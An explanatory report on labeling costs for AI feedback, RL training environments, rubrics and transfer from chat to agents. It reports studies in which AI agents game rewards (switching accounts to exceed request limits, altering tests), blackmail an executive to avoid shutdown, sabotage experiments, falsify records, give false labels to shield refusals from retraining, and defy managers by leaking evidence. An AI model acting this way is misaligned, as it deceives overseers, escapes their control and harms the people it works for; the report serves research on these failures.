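On Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless answers, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels alone to 89.6% when people labeled 6% of the pairs. On Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% when people labeled 7%. The gains were far smaller when people labeled the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

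Step 5 was essential. In tests with the smaller GPT-4o mini, five rounds raised accuracy on the first dataset from 75.0% to 87.7%, but only to 75.8% without the extra weight for human labels and the removal of doubtful labels. Adding a few human corrections to a large set of machine labels may therefore achieve little on its own.

The researchers then trained language models on the finished labels. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, the RLTHF-trained model beat a baseline 58.1% of the time on the first dataset, compared with 55.7% for a model trained on the full set of human labels and 49.2% for one trained on GPT-4o's labels.

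Xu and colleagues took the "human" answers from two existing datasets instead of collecting new ones. They reversed 25% of the labels in one dataset and 20% in the other because a reward model disagreed with them. This was meant to remove human errors, and a model trained on the reversed labels performed better. But a reward model had then helped define the right answers, which probably made them easier for another reward model to learn, so the gains may be smaller with real raters.

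#### Other ways to combine people and judges

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *ACT as Human*, used a second model to estimate how likely each machine label was to be wrong, then sent the likeliest errors to people. On most of their datasets, models trained on the resulting labels came within 2% of those trained entirely on human labels, with up to 90% less human work. A different model usually found errors better than the one that had made them. The tasks had definite answers, such as the make of a car in a photograph, so the reduction in human work may be smaller for judgments of tone or tact.

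Huo and colleagues used people to calibrate a judge rather than to correct its labels. They collected about 300 human comparisons and found which acoustic measurements predicted listeners' verdicts. They then gave Gemini 3.1 Pro those measurements as hints while it labeled more than 10,000 pairs. Its scores on aspects such as emotion and timing improved by 6.3 points on average, but its accuracy in choosing the better recording did not improve.

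#### When mixed schemes fail

These schemes work only if the judge's mistakes look doubtful. Suppose a judge reads only transcripts and approves every polite sentence that a voice assistant speaks in a threatening tone. The reward model will learn the same rule and match those labels, so they won't be flagged for human review. If a few labels happen to be correct, RLTHF may even reverse them because they contradict the pattern. Xu and colleagues do have people check some of the easy-looking labels first, but these make up less than 0.1% of the dataset. That check could reveal a judge that gets the whole task wrong, but probably not one that fails on a single rare behaviour.

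Even where a judge's low confidence is a useful warning, its high-confidence labels may not be accurate enough. The figures in *VibeVideoBench* imply that judges agreed with people on about 78% of the pairs whose scores were not nearly equal. If people labeled the third of pairs with the closest scores, judges would still mislabel more than a fifth of the rest.

People are also least reliable on the cases that reach them, as Broukhim and colleagues found with close pairs of answers. If these doubtful cases need nine raters each and ordinary ones need three, labeling only the doubtful 6% of items costs 18% as much as having three raters label every item.

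A small percentage can also be a large number of labels. The first dataset had 161,000 pairs, so 6% was about 9,700 human labels. At the illustrative prices, they would cost about $25,000 for short text and $3.4 million for agent trajectories. A developer with a few thousand trajectories would need fewer labels, but might not have enough data to train the reward model that finds the doubtful cases.

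A developer can have people review a random sample of the judge's confident labels, as with trajectories that a model has not flagged. For agents, reviewing that sample may cost more than producing all of the judge's labels.

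## Replacing labels with automatic checks and rubrics

Human raters and model judges must review each output they label. For many agent tasks, a developer can instead write one scoring rule and have a program apply it to every attempt. Scoring then costs little, even though agent tasks are among the most expensive to label. But the score covers only what the rule mentions, and an agent can sometimes raise its score by misbehaving.

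### How a training environment works

A training environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a holiday-rental website with invented listings. Each task in it consists of an instruction and a grader, which is usually an automatic check but can also be a model following a rubric. Barber and Denain, whose interviews with 18 people in the industry Epoch AI published in January 2026, give the example of finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. Training on that task has three steps:

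1. The agent attempts the task many times, searching and clicking through the copied site.
2. The grader compares each answer with the correct listing and gives it a 1 or a 0.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely.

The last step compares attempts at the same task, so the agent learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. Several interviewees wanted agents to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time.

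Automatic checks succeeded early for code because programmers had already written the tests. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes an automated pipeline that turned 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub into 21,336 tasks, keeping a change only if some tests failed before it and passed after it. Like forum votes on written answers, these tests are a by-product of work people did for other reasons.

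*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes automatic checks as exact in mathematics and code but only approximate in nearly every other domain. Even checks on code can be wrong. According to 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese article on data vendors, OpenAI stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and an audit of 138 of its tasks found real problems in 59.4%.

Automatic checks are far less useful for audio and video. A program can measure how loud a voice is, but nobody has a simple test for whether it pressures the listener.

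### What tasks and environments cost

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly agreed on the price of a task, while environments varied with how closely they copied the real product.

| Purchase | Typical price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| A copy of a simple website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| A close copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
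| A vendor contract | Often six to seven figures per quarter | Barber and Denain |

A buyer who wants exclusive use pays four to five times as much. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies, which typically cost $20,000 each. Developers can reuse the copies to train later models.

Like Mercor, other vendors of human-labeled data such as Surge and Handshake now sell environments. 茄子 reports that some researchers expect environments to replace human feedback in some situations. A developer may therefore have few agent labels because it chose to buy environments instead, even if it could have afforded more labels. But environments that score only results don't provide the missing judgments about conduct.

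### Mechanize's case for expensive tasks

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that developers should spend much more on each task because training on it uses so much computing. They expected an attempt to take 500,000 tokens within a year. They assumed 64 attempts per task, as in the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and valued computing at $15 per million tokens, the price of output from xAI's Grok 4. The computing for one task in one training run then costs

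$$500{,}000 \times 64 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$480$$

If the developer uses the task in five runs, the total is $2,400. Erdil and colleagues concluded that buying a $100 task to save money would make little sense, and predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task.

Their company, Mechanize, sells training environments, so it benefits if developers accept this argument. The result also depends heavily on the assumptions. At the 100,000 tokens per attempt that they considered typical in August 2025, five runs would cost $480 instead of $2,400.

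Ryan Greenblatt (2025), commenting on the forum post *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, thought the predicted spending on an average environment was perhaps ten times too high. Greenblatt noted that many tasks need fewer tokens and that a model's list price could easily be three times what its developer pays for computing. Greenblatt estimated that hard coding tasks cost $0.10 to $1 per attempt, or $32 to $320 for 320 attempts.

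The calculation shows how much computing a bad task can waste, but not how much more an agent learns from an expensive one.

Environments are attractive compared with labels partly because each task can be scored many times. If a developer buys a $20,000 website copy and 200 tasks at $1,000 each, each task costs $1,100 including its share of the website, about the same as three trajectory labels in the earlier worked example. But 64 attempts at a task in each of five runs produce 320 scores, at $3.44 per score before computing costs, which is close to the $2.61 for a short-text label.

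### What the score leaves out

Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. A coding agent might copy the solution from a later version of the same project. A better check can catch this by testing whether the agent did the work, but it won't help if the agent did the work and broke a rule along the way.

In a simplified version of a task from *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026), an agent has 20 data-processing jobs to finish by a deadline. It can run them on its own computer, which is slow, or send requests to an outside service. The agent can use two accounts, but the owner allows only ten requests in total across both. The agent can finish 14 jobs within that limit, which is enough for the owner.

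The agent makes ten requests from the first account, switches to the second and makes seven more. It finishes all 20 jobs and reports success.

| What the program records | What a human rater would object to |
|---|---|
| The agent finished all 20 jobs correctly and on time | Six of the jobs depended on requests that the owner had not allowed |
| Both accounts accepted the requests | The agent switched accounts to get around a limit it had read |
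| A credit reduced the second account's bill to zero | The agent still made seven unauthorized requests |
| The final message reports that all jobs are complete | The message doesn't mention the extra requests |
| The score is 1.0, compared with 0.7 for finishing 14 jobs within the limit | The attempt that scored 0.7 was better |

Training on these scores makes the account switch more likely. If a rater compared the two attempts and noticed the limit, training on that rater's judgment would make the switch less likely.

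Some checks don't penalize an agent for doing something extra. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) took correct solutions to benchmark tasks, added mistakes and ran the benchmarks' own checks. One AppWorld task asks an agent to request money from three coworkers who have not paid for a work dinner. If the agent sends one of them a second request, it still passes, because the check looks for a correct request to each person but doesn't count the requests.

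AppWorld's checks caught all 168 runs in which Abrich left out work or entered a wrong value. But they passed runs that repeated the last step in two of the five kinds of task where the repeat changed any data. When WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks in a browser, ran its check once after the agent submitted the form, it passed all 36 runs that filled in a field nobody had asked for.

Abrich chose the mistakes after reading the checking programs, so these figures don't show how often real agents make such mistakes undetected. But agents do make this kind of mistake. In AppWorld's own test runs, 29 failed attempts sent the same payment request twice. Adding one rule about the number of new records made the check reject every duplicate and still pass every correct run.

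### Evidence that rewarding results can worsen conduct

Shen tested whether agents learn to break limits when doing so raises their score. The instructions stated the rules, and every conflict task had an acceptable solution within them, but a solution that broke them could score higher than any that didn't. Shen trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, only on the value of its results, and another with a penalty for breaking a rule. The table shows the results for tasks with a request allowance like the one above, with 48 attempts per model at each limit.

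| | Before training | Rewarded for results only | Also penalized for violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the strict limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Completed the task within the strict limit | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done under the strict limit (0 to 1) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done when the owner allowed more requests (0 to 1) | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

All three versions reached the minimum goal in every attempt under the strict limit, so a pass-or-fail check could not have distinguished them. A developer who compared their output would have chosen the model that broke the limit most often. Its results with the larger allowance show that it had also become more capable.

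In another task, the agent had to repair software and publish a test report. Training on the reported score raised violations from 1 in 48 attempts to all 48. Even under looser rules, the amount of real repair work fell from 0.926 to 0.208, because the agent could get a high score by reusing an old report or changing the tests.

Mixing in harmless tasks only delayed the problem. When a quarter of the training tasks rewarded violations, the model made profitable violations in 18.8% of its attempts on the request task, compared with 81.3% after the same amount of training on conflict tasks alone. With further training on the mixture, the rate reached 97.9%.

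This is stronger evidence about cause than the matched-request tests, because the models started out identical and Shen changed only the reward. It shows that rewarding results can make conduct worse, but not that a shortage of preference labels does. Shen also built the conflicts deliberately, and nobody knows how common such conflicts are in commercial training data or whether larger models would respond the same way.

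#### Search agents

The harm can also be hard to see in ordinary use. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models to answer factual questions by searching. The reward depended on the final answer's correctness and the response's format, but not on what the models searched for. The researchers then gave the models harmful requests from four public benchmarks and used a model judge to score the responses and search queries.

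In ordinary use, the models refused about as firmly after training as before. Qwen's refusal score was 91.8 out of 100 before training and 92.5 after. But when a minimal prompt led the trained models to search before they could refuse, their search safety was up to 68.6% lower than the original Qwen models' and 69.6% lower than the original Llama model's. They often ran several harmful searches in a row.

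One explanation is that searches closely matching the question tend to find the answer, so they earn more reward even when the question is harmful. A developer who tested only refusals would have missed the change. The trained Llama model made harmful searches for 57.1% of the harmful requests when it had web access, even without the prompt.

#### Copying successful runs

Training on examples of successful work may cause similar problems even when no reward is used. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate examples of harmless web and coding tasks in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*. Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on ordinary web tasks rose from 2.4% to 22.4%, but the share of harmful web tasks it carried out also rose, from 23.8% to 61.9%.

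Some of that increase may only reflect skill, since an agent that can barely use a website can't do much harm on it. But Llama's refusal rate on the harmful web tasks also fell, from 31.8% to 7.9%. Qwen2.5-7B refused slightly more often after training but still carried out four times as many harmful tasks, so its skill seems to have grown faster than its tendency to refuse.

### Training on the boundaries themselves

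A program can reward good conduct if the environment records it. Shen's penalty subtracted 1 from the score of any attempt that broke a rule, even if the agent later corrected the violation. The model received no examples of permitted solutions.

The penalty has to exceed what the agent gains by breaking the rule. If V_c is the best score within the rules and V_s the best score outside them, the penalty λ must satisfy

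$$\lambda > V_s - V_c$$

In the example with 20 jobs, the gap is 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3. A penalty of 0.2 would leave the violation with a score of 0.8, still higher than 0.7, while a penalty of 1 would reduce its score to zero.

The penalized model still used extra requests in 93.8% of attempts when the owner allowed them, so the penalty did not just make it more timid. It also did better on some unfamiliar tasks. In a set where approvals and test reports could go out of date during the work, it completed 89.1% of attempts without a violation, compared with 53.1% for the model rewarded only for results. When permissions also changed, the rates fell to 56.3% and 45.3%.

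Adding the penalty late was much less effective. In a separate comparison, Shen took a model that had already learned to break the request limit and continued its training with the penalty. It still broke the limit in 34 of 48 attempts, compared with 44 for a copy whose training continued without the penalty. Developers should therefore include these checks from the start.

Yang and colleagues penalized the model's internal activity linked to harmful searches instead of using a written rule. This restored search safety to its original level with little loss of accuracy and only 0.3% more compute. They tested the fix with the same kind of prompt that had revealed the problem, so another approach might still produce harmful searches.

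For the hotel booking discussed earlier, the environment could record whether the user's approval came before the payment. A programmer might write this check in a few minutes, and it would then cover every attempt. It works because the developer already knows which action needs approval, but a program can't penalize an agent for a breach that nobody defined.

### Rubrics as a middle course

A rubric can cover work that no program can check, such as a legal memo, while still giving the developer one scoring rule for many attempts. A model usually decides whether each criterion is met. If criterion i has weight w_i, and s_i is 1 when the output meets it and 0 otherwise, a simple score is

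$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Rubrics can also include criteria with negative weights, which lower the score when the output does something undesirable.

#### Who writes them and what they cost

Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that people, often professionals hired through companies such as Mercor, still produced most rubrics. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language article, describes a Mercor project in which several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each question, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

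Suppose a rubric takes one person four hours and the other terms of the cost formula are the same as in the earlier worked cases. At $90 an hour, the rubric costs about $625. At $45, the starting rate in an advert that led one of those workers to Mercor, it costs $313. At $400, it costs about $2,780. Recruiters advertise that rate for civil rights lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

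A rubric costs about as much as a task in a training environment. The developer can reuse it for any number of answers to the same question, but a different question usually needs its own rubric. Models can write rubrics more cheaply than people, but a model may leave out the same problems that it misses when judging answers.

#### How models learn to satisfy the wording

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that, with an ordinary weighted score, easy criteria can make up for a missed critical one. For example, a rubric for medical advice might give 5 points for warning about a dangerous drug interaction and 1 point for each of eight minor details. An answer with the warning and two details would score 7 out of 13, while one with all eight details but no warning would score 8, so training would favour the dangerous answer. One remedy is to give no credit for a group of criteria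 unless the answer meets all of them.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found a broader version of this problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model to answer medical questions, using rubrics and a fairly reliable judge. Three stronger models then compared its answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't.

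The trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness on a seven-point scale, but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. The judges were all models, so people might have weighed length and completeness differently, but the loss of accuracy is harder to attribute to the judges' preferences.

This is probably because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for including particular content, and only 8.6% was for avoiding bad content or getting facts right. A longer answer is more likely to include the content that earns points, but also more likely to contain errors. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the weights. They found a milder imbalance, 76.1% to 22.5%, in HealthBench, whose rubrics were written by doctors.

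Safety criteria have the same weakness. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that the answer should advise consulting a healthcare provider. A model can meet it by adding the same sentence to every answer, regardless of whether the user needs urgent help.

Developers can add criteria for things to avoid, but these take extra time to write. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead proposes scoring outputs on a random selection of the criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to exploit a fixed list. This can't help with a fault that no criterion mentions. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubrics and repairs them before training.

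#### Behaviours that resist being written down

Some rules for good conduct are easy to write. "Asks before paying" describes a specific action that a rater or program can find in the log. It is much harder to write a rule for tact in a refusal. A response can meet a criterion such as "expresses sympathy" with a stock phrase, which may sound cold to someone who has just described a bereavement. It is also hard to write a rule for when an agent should stop and ask a question, because that depends on how much the user has already explained and how serious a wrong guess would be.

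Mahmoud and colleagues argue that an expert can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it could be misleading, overconfident or irrelevant. An expert also can't list every side effect an agent could cause.

Preference labels are still useful here because a rater can object to something that nobody anticipated. A developer can do most of the scoring with programs and rubrics, and have people who haven't seen the rubric compare some outputs from before and after training. For agents, 100 such comparisons would cost about $35,000 at the illustrative price. If the scores have risen but the raters prefer the older runs, the developer can use their reasons to find missing criteria.

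## Training on a cheaper format and relying on transfer

A developer can train good behaviour in a format that is cheap to label, usually text chat, and rely on it transferring to formats that are expensive to label. Model judges, automatic checks and rubrics, by contrast, all score outputs in the expensive format. Transfer has both failed and succeeded in Anthropic's work on Claude. Ordinary chat training left the models willing to blackmail people when they worked as agents, but a small amount of a different kind of chat training nearly eliminated this in the company's tests.

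### Why Claude 4 misbehaved as an agent

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers, each as an email agent at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The researchers had written the scenario so that blackmail looked like the model's only way to achieve its goal, and they knew of no such case in real use.

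Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for Claude 4's behaviour: its behavioural training accidentally rewarded it, its training in other skills had a bad side effect, or its safety training had gaps. They now think the gaps were mainly responsible. The vast majority of the data used to make Claude 4 helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat without tool use, which had been enough when people mostly used the models for chat. Anthropic does not say that it left out tools because of cost.

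Two findings support this explanation. Better safety data greatly reduced the misbehaviour, and further reinforcement learning also reduced it instead of making it worse, which counts against the first two explanations. But better data might have reduced the misbehaviour even if other training had caused it. A more direct test would be to retrain Claude 4 with agent data and change nothing else.

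The researchers think that a model without relevant safety training falls back on what it learned from general text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Claude Sonnet 4 did misbehave more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

### Training on refusals, reasons and advice

Kutasov and colleagues then compared ways to fix the problem in Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model misbehaved in three dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

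| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An agent resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| An agent resists them and reasons about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Chat advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting step | – | 19% |

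The first dataset had about 10,000 examples, and a model had removed any in which the agent gave in to the temptation. Training on it still barely helped. Choosing examples with the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF training worked even worse, and the researchers suspect that its scores were a poor measure of conduct in these situations. A developer that relies on transfer should test its reward model as well as the model it is training.

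To get better examples, the researchers told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, act openly and leave final decisions to people. They deleted this instruction before training on the responses. The agent resisted the temptation in both datasets, but in the second it more often explained its refusal in terms of its values.

In the advice dataset, the user, not the AI, faces the dilemma. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to disrupt more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to choose a limit, explains why the people responsible for the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approval. The dataset contains only chat, but it worked as well as an agent dataset 28 times its size. The article's introduction gives the resulting misbehaviour rate as zero, while its later comparisons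 imply about 1%.

Advice data also improved behaviour beyond the three dilemmas. The model trained on it had the best overall score on a broader automated test of misbehaviour. By contrast, training on temptations like those in the test did not improve behaviour on other tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the original scenario but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

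Most of the improvement came from the final rewriting step. Claude reread each answer alongside the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's published description of how the model should think and behave) and revised the answer to fit. Without this step the rate was 19%, barely better than with no added data, so the chat advice format alone does not explain the improvement.

This method is much cheaper than labeling agent trajectories. At the list price used earlier, $15 per million tokens, writing 3 million tokens once costs $45, while one trajectory label in the worked example costs $352. Drafting and rewriting would multiply the $45 several times, and the researchers had to try many datasets before finding one that worked.

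### Documents, stories and unused tools

Some of the training data consisted of documents rather than conversations. The researchers had Claude write articles about its constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well, then trained a model on them before its chat training. A large, carefully designed collection cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

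Kutasov and colleagues also changed the chat tasks that Anthropic used to train models to refuse harmful requests. They kept the user requests the same, but added descriptions of tools the model could call and made the system prompts more varied. The tools were never useful for the task. Misbehaviour in the agent tests fell somewhat faster during training. The researchers describe the effect as substantial in the introduction, but as "small but significant" in the results section. Because they changed the tools and the system prompts together, the result doesn't show how much the tools alone helped. Still, adding tool descriptions needs no new human labels, so a developer could try it at little cost.

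Extensive chat training that made Claude behave well in chat did not guarantee that it would behave well as an agent. Chat data that explained the reasons for good conduct largely closed the gap on these tests, so the missing training did not have to come from agent data. A developer short of agent labels should therefore check what its chat data teaches before assuming that it needs more agent data.

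### What the new training did not fix

The experiments mostly used small and medium-sized Claude models, and the researchers do not fully understand why some of the methods work. They do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training tasks reward cheating.

A model may also score low partly because it suspects it is being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed internal activity linked to that suspicion.

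Lynch and colleagues searched for new failures in simulated workplaces. Anthropic had applied its improved methods to every Claude model since Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the original tests. The table shows how Opus 4.5 and later models did in three of the new tests.

| Model | Interfered with a training run but told the team | Altered records to hide a payment | Gave a false label |
|---|---|---|---|
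| Opus 4.5 | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 | – |
| Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 62% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 82% |
| Opus 4.7 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 83% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 74% |

In the first test, the model worked at an AI company and had moral objections to an experiment on another model. The Claude models often blocked or changed the experiment without permission but never hid it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11. In the second test, a company founder wanted to hide a $35,000 payment to himself. Several models from other developers altered the records in at least 17 of 20 runs.

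In the third test, the judge had to label whether another model had obeyed its operator, in cases where that model had openly refused on ethical grounds. Claude judges often gave the false label "compliant" when the prompt included a warning that "non-compliant" labels would help train such refusals out of future models. When the warning was instead that "compliant" labels would do this, Opus 4.8's rate of false labels fell from 74% to 3%. A stricter definition of compliance also reduced false labels, but several Claude judges then often refused to give any label. A developer that uses AI feedback can check its own judge by reversing the stated use of the labels and seeing whether its answers change.

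In another scenario, Opus 4.5 found evidence that its company was about to publish a misleading safety result. Managers told it to drop the matter, but after the product launched, it gave a nervous employee the evidence and helped her word a post to outside researchers. In this test and in the first and third, the models acted on moral objections. Teaching an agent ethical reasons may therefore not be enough to teach it the limits of its authority. The study did not compare models with and without the new training, so it cannot show whether that training made such behaviour more or less likely.

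These figures don't measure how often the models fail in real use, because the researchers searched for scenarios that caused failures. A rate of 5 in 20 runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 11% to 47%.

### Easy examples for hard tasks

Researchers have studied a similar shortcut within text, where a developer trains on questions that are easy to label and hopes the model improves on hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured how much of the benefit of hard training data a model gets from easy data:

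$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{none}}{\text{hard} - \text{none}}$$

Each term is the model's accuracy on hard questions after training on easy data, on hard data or not at all. If accuracy is 50% without training, 60% after training on hard data and 58% after training on easy data, easy data recovers 80% of the gain from hard data.

In tests on science, mathematics and general knowledge, training on easy data usually recovered 70% to 100%. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. For college science questions, training on eighth-grade science recovered 74%, while training on third-grade science recovered 57%. The researchers think that easy examples mainly prompt the model to use knowledge it already has.

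Easy data can be a better purchase than hard data. When hard examples cost twice as much, spending the same money on easy ones more often gave better results on hard questions. Easy data also gave better results in one test where 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. In the earlier worked example, an agent label costs 135 times as much as a text label. At those prices, text labels would improve agents more for the same money even if each one helped only 1% as much as an agent label, until adding more text labels stopped helping.

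Later studies are less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the answers of thousands of language models to rank the questions in six datasets by difficulty, then divided each dataset into ten levels. Training a model on one level mostly helped it with nearby levels and sometimes made it worse at distant ones.

The two studies disagree partly because they define difficulty differently. Hase and colleagues mainly used human measures, such as school grade, which Kordi and colleagues found had little to do with what is hard for models. Human difficulty is more relevant to labeling costs, because people do the labeling. But a developer that wants to predict where transfer will fail should also check which cases are hard for its model.

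In reinforcement learning, training on hard examples often works better than training on easy ones. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) found gains of up to 47% from training on the hardest tenth of examples, compared with 3% to 15% from easy ones. Easy examples help less because a model stops learning from tasks it always passes. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models trained on hard problems could still solve easy ones, but those trained on easy problems did poorly on hard ones.

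Training only on hard examples can also make a model worse on unfamiliar data. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), an image model trained this way improved by 7% on pictures like those in its training set but got 14% worse on an unfamiliar set. Training on examples of medium difficulty gave more balanced results.

Reward models may transfer better than the models they train. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that models trained to write solutions did worse when moving from easy problems to hard ones or the reverse. But according to Kordi and colleagues' summary of that work, reward models trained on easy tasks can generalize to harder ones. Such transfer would help a developer whose raters can judge only simple cases.

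None of these studies tested a change of format. A hard science question still only requires a correct answer, whereas an agent's task also requires using tools, keeping track of permissions and stopping at the right time.

### Text preferences for images and video

The *MSRL* reward model, built by Wang and colleagues, is a more direct test of transfer between formats. It learned in three stages:

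1. It practised judging 400,000 pairs of text answers.
2. It judged 20,000 pairs from image and video tasks, with a written caption in place of each image or video.
3. It judged another 20,000 pairs with the real images and videos.

On a benchmark of answers about images, the finished model chose the better answer 75.9% of the time, compared with 66.6% for a comparable model trained only on the image and video preferences. Removing the text stage lowered accuracy to 68.8%, while removing the third stage lowered it only to 72.6%, so text provided much of the improvement. But the second stage also used preference labels from image and video tasks, so even the version without the third stage did not rely on text labels alone.

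Accuracy on a second image benchmark rose more on the safety questions, from 84.3% to 96.4%, than across the whole benchmark, from 76.2% to 80.5%. A developer would hope for this result if a rule about harmful answers is the same with or without an image.

The results for generated video are harder to interpret. Accuracy rose from 68.3% to 81.4% on GenAI-Bench but only from 78.2% to 80.1% on another benchmark. Knowing only which two generators made the videos was enough to predict 74% of GenAI-Bench's labels, so the larger gain there may be weak evidence of better judgment of motion.

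A developer can also combine two existing models without further training. In *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) took a text reward model and a vision model built from the same language model, and combined the changes that training had made to each one's parameters. On the same benchmark of answers about images, the best combination scored 59.7%, compared with 38.9% for the text reward model and 42.9% for the vision model.

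Guessing would score 50%, so the result is useful evidence of transfer, but the reward model is weak. Its score fell to 44.5% when the researchers withheld the images, which shows that it was using them. They needed only 400 preference examples to choose the settings, so a developer could use this method as a quick first test.

Adding more text preference data does not always help. *RoVRM* (2024), an earlier visual reward model, selected its text data carefully because some text preferences can conflict with those needed for images.

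### What text labels miss in speech

Broukhim and colleagues note that most preference research on speech uses text datasets converted to speech by software. In their study, readers and listeners chose the same answer on only 53 of 100 prompts, close to chance, so a text label can be a poor substitute for an audio label even when the words are identical.

Some problems with spoken answers are visible in a transcript. *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a speech model's answers averaged 326 words and that over 13% of their content could not be spoken aloud. It links this to habits common in text models. Instructing the model to use a spoken style raised its score only from 2.91 to 2.94, while training it on preferences for speech-friendly answers worked better. Raters could produce many of those labels by reading, as long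 as they knew the answer was meant for listening.

Tone, rhythm and emphasis are different because the transcript doesn't contain them. *SDiaReward* compared judgments of wording with judgments of sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the more conversational wording 98.8% of the time, but identified the real human recording over a synthetic one only 72.6% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs of spoken dialogues identified the human recording 96.6% of the time. A model can do this partly by spotting synthetic speech, so a high score doesn't prove that it judges tone well.

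Subtle differences in delivery remain difficult to judge even with training on speech. The judge in *REAL* improved from 54% to 65% on these differences, and from 68% to 84% on an easier test.

Training a voice on its transcript alone can make it sound worse. *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025) rewarded a speech generator for producing words that software could transcribe correctly. The speech stayed intelligible but became almost monotone. Training on only 200 human preference pairs per round restored the variation. At the rates Broukhim and colleagues paid, having nine listeners judge each of 200 pairs would cost about $816. For qualities like prosody, buying a few labels of the audio itself is better than looking for a substitute.

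### Reward models for long documents

A reward model trained on short answers can often process a long document, but its score may not reflect the whole document. A report can have 50 good paragraphs and still fail because its conclusion contradicts a table near the beginning. Training on short answers does little to train a reward model to detect this kind of error. In OpenAI's book project, raters who judged short pieces could not see many of the errors that mattered in the full summary.

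Hase and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that training on short examples transfers to longer ones. Two of their measures of difficulty were question length and answer length, and training on easy data still gave at least 70% of the benefit of training on hard data. But they used exam-style questions, which are far shorter than a research report.

A developer can test a short-text reward model on long reports without paying experts to read them. The developer takes reports that experts have already approved and damages a copy of each, for example by reversing a finding or removing an important warning. The reward model should score the original higher. The developer can also move the damaged passage further from the evidence that contradicts it to see whether accuracy falls with distance. The copies should be about as long as the originals, so that the model can't succeed by preferring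 longer documents.

### When transfer is plausible

Transfer is most plausible when the same principle applies in both formats and only the setting changes. For example, the reason not to blackmail someone is the same whether a model is advising a user or sending emails itself. It also helps if people can explain the principle and the model can recognize when it applies. Even then, transfer can fail, as it did when models refused harmful requests in chat but carried them out with tools.

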